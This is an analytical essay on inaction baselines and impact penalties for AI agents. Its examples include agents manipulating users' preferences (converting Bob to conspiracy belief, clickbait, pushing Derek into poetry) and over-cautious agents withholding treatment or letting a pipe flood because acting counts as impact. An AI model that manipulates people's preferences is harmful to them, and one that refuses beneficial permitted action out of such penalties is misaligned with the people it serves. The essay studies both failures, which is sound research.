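The inaction baseline can be applied to what a person wants as well as to their physical surroundings. An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every policy that maximises it influences them, even by accident.

In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and at each step the agent can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a believer, and doing nothing turns him back into a sceptic. The two Bobs score these actions very differently:

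| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

If the agent maximises real-time reward, it adds up the scores Bob gives at each step according to his preferences at that step. Over three steps, showing the content every time gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 30. The agent therefore converts Bob whenever it has at least three steps, even though he hates the prospect beforehand. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come closest to maximising real-time reward. If only Bob's final preferences count, one step is enough, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion a score of 100.

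### Holding people to their first preferences

One remedy is to add up the rewards for all steps using the preferences the person had at the start. The agent then never shows conspiracy content to a Bob who starts out sceptical. But if Bob already believes the conspiracy at the start, the agent's best policy is to keep showing him the content, and if he somehow lost his belief, the agent would convert him back. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning Bob's preferences might not help, because a Bob who still believed would ask for more conspiracy content.

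Lock-in can also lead an agent to obstruct someone. In the paper's version of the cooking game Overcooked, doing a job makes the player enjoy it more. The player initially cares about the score and delivering soup, but doesn't enjoy putting onions in pots. A robot partner that judges by these initial preferences has an incentive to stop the player from picking up an onion, even when using the onion would raise the score. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

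An agent that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences can also push them away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and receive a reward of −10 per step. The agent counts only his original ambition, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues point out that this objective puts no limit on how miserable the later Derek could be.

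### The preferences people would have had anyway

The agent could instead judge each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment without the agent. If Bob would have tired of conspiracy theories on his own within a year, the agent would judge the second year's content by the tastes of a sceptic. This removes the lock-in, but it ties the agent to the way Bob's preferences were already going to develop.

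How much that matters depends on what the agent is for. Suppose a therapy chatbot judges its work by the preferences Charlie would have without therapy, and Charlie approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If he would have come to question them anyway, the chatbot has a reason to prepare for that. If only therapy would make him question them, the chatbot is working from the preferences of a Charlie who would rather hear that he is right.

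This objective does not always prevent influence either. Without the agent, Derek would never try poetry and find out that he dislikes it, so his natural preferences stay ambitious and the agent pushes him into poetry. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns more reward than ordinary news from readers who still trust the site, but it leaves them disillusioned. If they had seen only news, they would still trust the site, so an agent that judges by the preferences they would have had serves them clickbait even when they are disillusioned.

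Work on recommender systems had already compared preferences with their natural course. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who were more predictable when they had certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users towards those tastes. To discourage this, the researchers also scored its choices by each user's initial tastes and by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, and added both scores to its original objective.

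| Engagement, as judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommender was maximising the sum, so its lead on that measure is expected. The lead also remained, at 15.52 to 3.36, when both recommenders trained on a model of users built from the users' past choices, which is more encouraging. A real company would have to train its recommender this way because it cannot observe its users' true preferences.

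The 2022 paper acknowledges that its method also penalises harmless shifts, and that nobody should want a system that keeps tastes static. The random feed is also a stand-in for the ideal comparison, a user who could see all the content and choose freely among it, because no such user exists. In the simulation, even the random feed moved people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Other researchers have used a chronological feed or no platform as the neutral case, and each choice could give a different picture of how tastes would change naturally.

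In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's motive for influencing people. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, as a person's political beliefs might be. They calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had followed its natural course, whatever the agent did.

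In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. The agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path after being pushed, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent therefore doesn't try to keep things as they are, but it also has no reason to help the person out of the river.

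When Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Removing the agent's motive to influence people protects them only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption "stability" and consider it hard to prove, which is partly why the 2024 definition of influence is broader.

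### Forbidding influence, or giving every self a veto

Designers could forbid the agent from influencing preferences at all. It would maximise real-time reward using only policies that leave the person's preferences on the same course they would have taken under inaction. Bob would remain a sceptic, and Derek would not take up poetry. In most of the examples, however, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. A therapy chatbot is meant to change how people think, so the constraint would rule out much of its job.

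Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a condition that permits influence when every version of the person would accept the result. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if:

expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ

This has to hold for every θ the agent could bring about. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making another version worse off.

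The condition does allow the agent to help in some cases. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The agent may therefore persuade Taylor to take either career. The condition generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. If only the later judgment counted, Bob's conversion would be allowed.

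Bob's case shows how strict the condition is. Every time the agent shows conspiracy content, it lowers the sceptical Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so any plan that includes the content fails the condition. Derek's assistant also does nothing, because the unhappy poet he might become would object. Carroll and colleagues regard that as the right result, though Derek gets no help with what he wants most.

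A more persuasive agent would presumably face more vetoes, since it could bring about more versions of a person. Some of those versions might hold views that nobody would endorse today, but they could still block a change that everyone else welcomed.

### Bob and Diana

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The table shows the optimal behaviour in the three cases when at least three steps remain and Bob starts as a sceptic.

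| What the agent maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Reward judged by initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Reward judged by natural preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Real-time reward, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
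| Unambiguous desirability | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row because the paper gives their cases identical numbers. Many people would want the agent to leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch, and no rule that uses only those numbers can do both. The examples of the vase and the sushi on the conveyor belt had the same problem. Some people would reasonably say the trainer should leave Diana alone too, but the model provides no way to decide whether they are right.

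Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Designers have to choose between adding value only where a person's selves, before and after any change, all agree, which favours inaction, and making contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might manage such trade-offs, because people help friends whose wishes change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of how to weigh one self against another. Where no action is unambiguously good, they suggest that designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

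Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, so an agent that follows the test would probably often do nothing. They consider influence unavoidable and not bad in itself, and point out that moral education and public health programmes shape preferences on purpose. Their agent would do what it estimated would improve people's well-being, within several limits.

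One limit caps how much the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, can conflict. This might help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If she values being fit, a nudge brings her current wants closer to her lasting values, whereas Bob's conversion could set his new tastes against his older values. The 2024 examples leave out what either of them values in the long run.

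Another limit is on how strongly the person, looking back at the end, would prefer that things had gone differently. This alone would not protect Bob, because once converted he is delighted. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far the agent's influence may differ from that of a reference policy. This policy need not be inaction. It could be a human tutor's, which would let an AI tutor change its pupils about as much as a good teacher does. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and designers would have to choose the tutor. If they chose one who taught conspiracy theories, the agent could convert Bob and stay within the limit.

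## Is doing nothing a neutral choice?

Under either inaction baseline, an agent that never acts has a deviation of zero, whatever happens to the people around it. Adam Shimi questioned this in a comment on Victoria Krakovna's post. He wrote that the default is not always what should happen, as when a car is about to kill a pedestrian. He suggested penalising an agent for changing a good default but expecting it to depart from a bad one.

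Krakovna answered this question by saying that the baseline is what happens by default, not what should happen. Telling the agent what should happen, she explained, would usually take human input for each new environment, which impact measures try to avoid. She compared doing nothing with never deploying the agent. If someone dies in the meantime, she reasoned, the agent is not responsible, so the death is not part of its impact.

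Her comparison suits a baseline that runs from the start. It suits the car less well, because the agent itself set the car moving.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people share the moral idea behind Krakovna's answer. Philosophers call it the doctrine of doing and allowing, and it holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate it with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and someone who cannot move is blocking the only path that will get you there in time. Most people think it would be wrong to drive over that person, even though the five will otherwise drown.

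The best-known objection comes from the philosopher James Rachels, who in 1975 compared two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones goes in intending to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

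One pair of cases can't establish that much. Both men want the boy dead, and their malice may hide a difference that matters in other cases, as it seems to in Foot's example of the path. But Jones's case does show that allowing a death can be terrible when preventing it would require almost no sacrifice.

The doctrine also supports an impact penalty less than it first appears to. It treats the reasons against allowing harm as weaker than the reasons against causing it, but they still count. Suppose a death that an agent causes counts as 10 and a death that it allows counts as 1. The agent would not run over one person to save five, but it would give up 0.5 of reward to pull a drowning child out of a pond. An agent with an inaction baseline gives no weight to the drowning and is penalized for the rescue.

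Keeping still doesn't always count as allowing harm, either. In a case from Jonathan Bennett that MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. Lying there seems to be a way of killing them. The same applies to a robot that has come to rest on a patient's air hose. If it was already there when the comparison began, its no-op still has a deviation of zero.

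### Harmful compared with what?

Designers could penalise harm instead of change, but they would first need a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed one in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), an earlier paper than the 2025 critique with the same title. They compare how a person fares with how the same person would have fared if the agent had taken a default action:

h = the average of max(0, U_default − U_actual)

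The agent maximises U − λh, where U is how well off the person is. The λh term adds a penalty when the agent makes someone worse off than the default, and is zero when it makes them better off.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1, while the harm of treatment 1 is zero. At any positive λ, the agent chooses treatment 1, as most doctors would.

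This penalty allows far more improvement than a penalty on change does. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 changes the fate of 30 patients in every 100, all for the better. If survival were the specified reward, an agent penalised for each changed fate would score treatment 1 at 0.8 − 0.3λ and no treatment at 0.5. It would therefore withhold the treatment whenever λ was above 1, while the harm-averse agent would never withhold it.

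The agent can still be too cautious. Suppose only treatment 2 is available. Out of every 100 patients, it saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. The agent compares 0.8 − 0.1λ with 0.5, so when λ is above 3 it withholds the treatment, and 30 more patients in every 100 die.

All these figures depend on taking no treatment as the default. The next table changes the default, on the assumption that treatment 2 kills a random fifth of the patients who receive it. Each entry is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the default.

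| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Whichever action is the default has a harm of zero because it is compared with itself. If the default is treatment 1, the normal standard of care, but it has run out, the agent compares 0.8 − 0.16λ for treatment 2 with 0.5 − 0.3λ for doing nothing. It then gives treatment 2 at every λ, even though the medicine and the patient are the same as before.

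Richens and colleagues accept that whether someone did harm depends on the default. They describe a doctor who ignores guidelines requiring treatment 1 and gives the patient nothing, and a passer-by with no duty of care who also gives nothing. The doctor did harm because the natural default for a doctor is treatment 1, while the passer-by, whose natural default is no treatment, only failed to help. An agent with an inaction baseline is always in the passer-by's position, even if its job is to care for patients.

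In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to measuring harm against a default action. If the default is to follow the guidelines, and a doctor who follows them prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug itself did harm should use no treatment as the default. That is reasonable, but it means choosing a new default for each question.

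Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of well-being. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes them to be worse off than they would have been under some alternative. Not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but the same act doesn't harm a waiter in a country where they can't.

In their example of a self-driving car, the choice of default can determine whether the car harmed its passenger, Bob. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring him. The outcome is worth 1 to Bob if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle. If the default is 1, the car harmed Bob, though the manufacturer can argue that doing nothing would have been worse. If the default is 0.5, the car did not harm him. Bob adds that the car could have alerted him and that he would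 have steered round the obstacle. The definition does not settle the separate question of whether the model should include that option.

A default utility makes the agent responsible for some things it merely allows. If the residents' default is a dry hall, a robot that walks past the leaking pipe harms them. But a default can also assign blame too widely, as Richens and colleagues show. In their example, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving Bob a club, unaware that Eve is about to rob him and would leave him alone if he had one. The default must be high enough for Eve's robbery to count as harm, but then Alice's decision to keep her clubs also counts as harm.

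Some philosophers define harm by comparing a person with their own past. Unruh defends a hybrid account, on which someone suffers harm if they become worse off than they were earlier, or if their well-being is negative. The first condition uses the person's earlier welfare as a starting-state baseline. The second needs no comparison, so it covers someone who has always been miserable, whom a starting-state baseline would leave as they are.

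### When every option might do harm

Telling the agent to take no risks may not help a designer avoid these problems. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that such a rule gives no guidance, because doing nothing is also risky. He is criticizing strong versions of the principle, which require regulation whenever there is a possible danger to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

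A strong rule against risk forbids both regulating and not regulating in each of the following cases, because both carry risks. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it passes long tests protects people from side effects, but some patients will die waiting for it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Stricter limits on arsenic in American tap water might have saved from about five to more than a hundred lives a year, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells with even more arsenic.

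An agent with an impact penalty avoids getting stuck in this way only because its designers have set the penalty for inaction to zero. Similarly, Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people attend to some of the risks and overlook the rest, which he attributes partly to a dislike of losses and a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

Sunstein does not object to weaker versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This warning against inaction also applies to an agent that lets a river grow dirtier because cleaning it would be an impact. Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence justifies more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger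 evidence a regulation. A household robot that finds a damp patch could similarly look more closely, then tell someone, then turn off the water as the evidence of a leak grows stronger.

MacAskill and Mogensen also arrive at paralysis, but they start from the prohibition on doing harm and trace the long-term effects of an ordinary action. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people on the road. Even tiny delays can change when a couple conceives, and therefore which child is born. That child will grow up, drive and affect other families. Over the centuries, your trip will cause many fatal accidents and prevent about as many, and you can't foresee any of them.

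They compare this with rolling enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you earn a dollar either way. Anyone who thinks that doing harm counts for more than doing good should refuse to roll. The same reasoning would rule out driving to the supermarket and most other actions.

The harm-averse agent from the medical example has this problem too. Suppose a trip is worth g, and it eventually causes N deaths and prevents N others, each counting as 1. Compared with staying at home, the trip scores:

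g + N − (1 + λ)N = g − λN

If N is 1,000 and λ is only 0.1, the unforeseen deaths lower the score by the equivalent of 100 lives, and the benefit of the groceries is too small to make up for that. Only people who would have existed anyway can be harmed in this way, but MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the trip. An inaction baseline has a similar problem with the weather.

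They think the absurd conclusion that we should sit still counts against the moral rules that lead to it, and they consider several ways out. One is that the trip is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them, so nobody can complain about it beforehand. They reject this using a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town could buy a computer-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer on average, yet buying it seems wrong.

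The ambulance case does not seem close enough to the supermarket trip to settle the matter. The ambulance drives on and kills a particular person who is visibly in its path, while nobody is in that position when you set off for milk. Averaging over unforeseeable effects, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed for the weather, looks like a fair reply for an agent doing household chores, but foreseeable harms would still have to be weighed in some other way.

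MacAskill and Mogensen themselves favour a different way to avoid near-total inaction. If some actions can be expected to improve the distant future, their benefits might outweigh the unforeseen harms, and people would have a demanding duty to take them. An agent that followed this duty would always be trying to improve the world, which is nearly the opposite of low impact.

### Reversing the question

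Two human biases, omission bias and status quo bias, may partly explain the appeal of the no-op. People with omission bias prefer a harmful result of not acting to a less harmful result of acting. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates status quo bias with a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

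Some customers may have adapted to the supply they had, for example by buying a generator, so this may not all be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord say that further experiments have ruled out many such explanations for the wider pattern. Status quo bias favors the starting state and omission bias favors the results of inaction, so the two biases correspond roughly to two baselines. The language models in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas also tended to recommend inaction.

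Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias in a judgment about some quantity, such as human intelligence or the length of life:

1. Someone thinks that raising the quantity would make things worse.
2. Ask them whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby one. Few levels are like that, so they owe an explanation.
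4. If they can't give one, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose the shared flat's thermostat is at 17 degrees when somebody switches on a robot whose specified reward doesn't mention temperature. With a starting-state baseline, the robot would score both 16 and 18 degrees as worse than 17, only because the thermostat started at 17. If it had started at 12, the robot would have scored 12 as best. A penalty on distance from the baseline ranks any starting level above the levels near it, so the penalty fails the test by design.

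The designers can defend the penalty when the robot doesn't know which way to turn the thermostat. Suppose the tenants' discomfort is the square of the distance from 20 degrees. At the current setting of 17 degrees it is 9. It would be 4 at 18 degrees and 16 at 16 degrees. A robot that knew nothing about the tenants and changed the thermostat by one degree at random would raise their discomfort from 9 to 10 on average. The test shows that there is probably a better temperature, but not whether it is higher or lower. This justifies penalising a robot for changing the temperature if it can't find out, but it is a weak reason to penalise one that could ask the tenants.

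Their double reversal test imagines that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe, permanent treatment would raise it by the same amount. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison is disappearing, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start, and surely nobody should add more poison to prevent that. But then people have accepted the same outcome that the treatment would have produced without the poison, which is a strong reason to think the treatment would have been good even then.

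In the flat example, a draught could play the role of the poison. The tenants turn up the heating to stay at 17 degrees, and a builder later seals the window, so the temperature starts rising to 19. A robot with the starting-state baseline turns the heating back down. With either inaction baseline, the robot doesn't intervene, and the flat stays at 19. But neither inaction baseline would have led the robot to warm the flat from 17 to 19 itself.

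Bostrom and Ord point out that the status quo in the story could mean either the current level or whatever results if nobody intervenes. The same two meanings occur in impact penalties. Their test is meant for judgments about consequences, though, and they accept that doing something and allowing it might differ morally in other ways. So a designer can defend the robot's behaviour by saying that it must not make large changes itself, but not by saying that 19 degrees would be worse.

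### Reasons to keep what exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that some bias towards existing things was right. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that people have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. If Alice's vase is worth 10 to her by any ordinary measure and a shop sells one worth 11, she may reasonably keep hers. The reversal test doesn't count against this view, because Alice doesn't claim that 10 is the best possible value for a vase.

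Cohen's argument supports a much more selective rule than an impact penalty, because it applies only to things that have value. It gives no reason to preserve a disease or a wobble in a table. An impact penalty also protects too little in one respect. If the robot breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical copy, a measure that records only shapes and positions shows no deviation, even though Alice has lost the vase she cared about.

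Old arrangements may also have uses that a newcomer can't see. G. K. Chesterton advised in 1929 that nobody should remove a fence across a road until they know why it is there. A stool that seems to be blocking Alice's kitchen door may be keeping a toddler away from the stove. Bostrom and Ord give some weight to the biological version of this argument. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right, since evolution would have weeded out much worse ones. But a taste for sugar, which helped people when food was scarce, harms them now that it isn't.

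Their conditions carry over quite well to a house or an office. The age of an arrangement is good evidence for it if circumstances have changed little, if people have had the time and means to try alternatives, and if the arrangement lasted because it was useful to them. A stool that someone moves back every morning easily meets these conditions, but a form that a company has used since 1985 because nobody had the authority to change it does not. In either case, the argument justifies finding out what the thing is for, and it loses its force once the agent knows.

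Change itself also causes disruption. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably not be worth the trouble, since people have designed clothes, buildings and vehicles for their present height. But they stress that such disruption happens once, while the benefits of a good change can last. This supports penalizing an agent once for each change, as the stepwise baseline does, but not again at every step for a repair it finished long ago.

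A final argument is about who should choose. When Shimi asked about defaults that should not happen, Alex Turner replied by asking how anyone knows what should happen. On this view, an agent that leaves large matters alone lets the people who have to live with the result decide them. A machine can wrong people by making a change without asking them, even if they would have welcomed it, just as a neighbour shouldn't repaint your house without asking, even in a colour you like.

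This seems the best reason for restraint, because it holds even when the agent is right about what would be good. But it counts against the starting-state baseline, since a robot that takes away the painter's brush to preserve a white wall is overruling the residents. It also has little force against mending a wobbly table, because Alice would hardly feel that the repair had taken a decision away from her.

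Waiting leaves the choice with people only if they know there is one and have time to make it. If the pipe bursts at midnight and the robot tells no one until breakfast, the hall floods before the residents can decide what to do.
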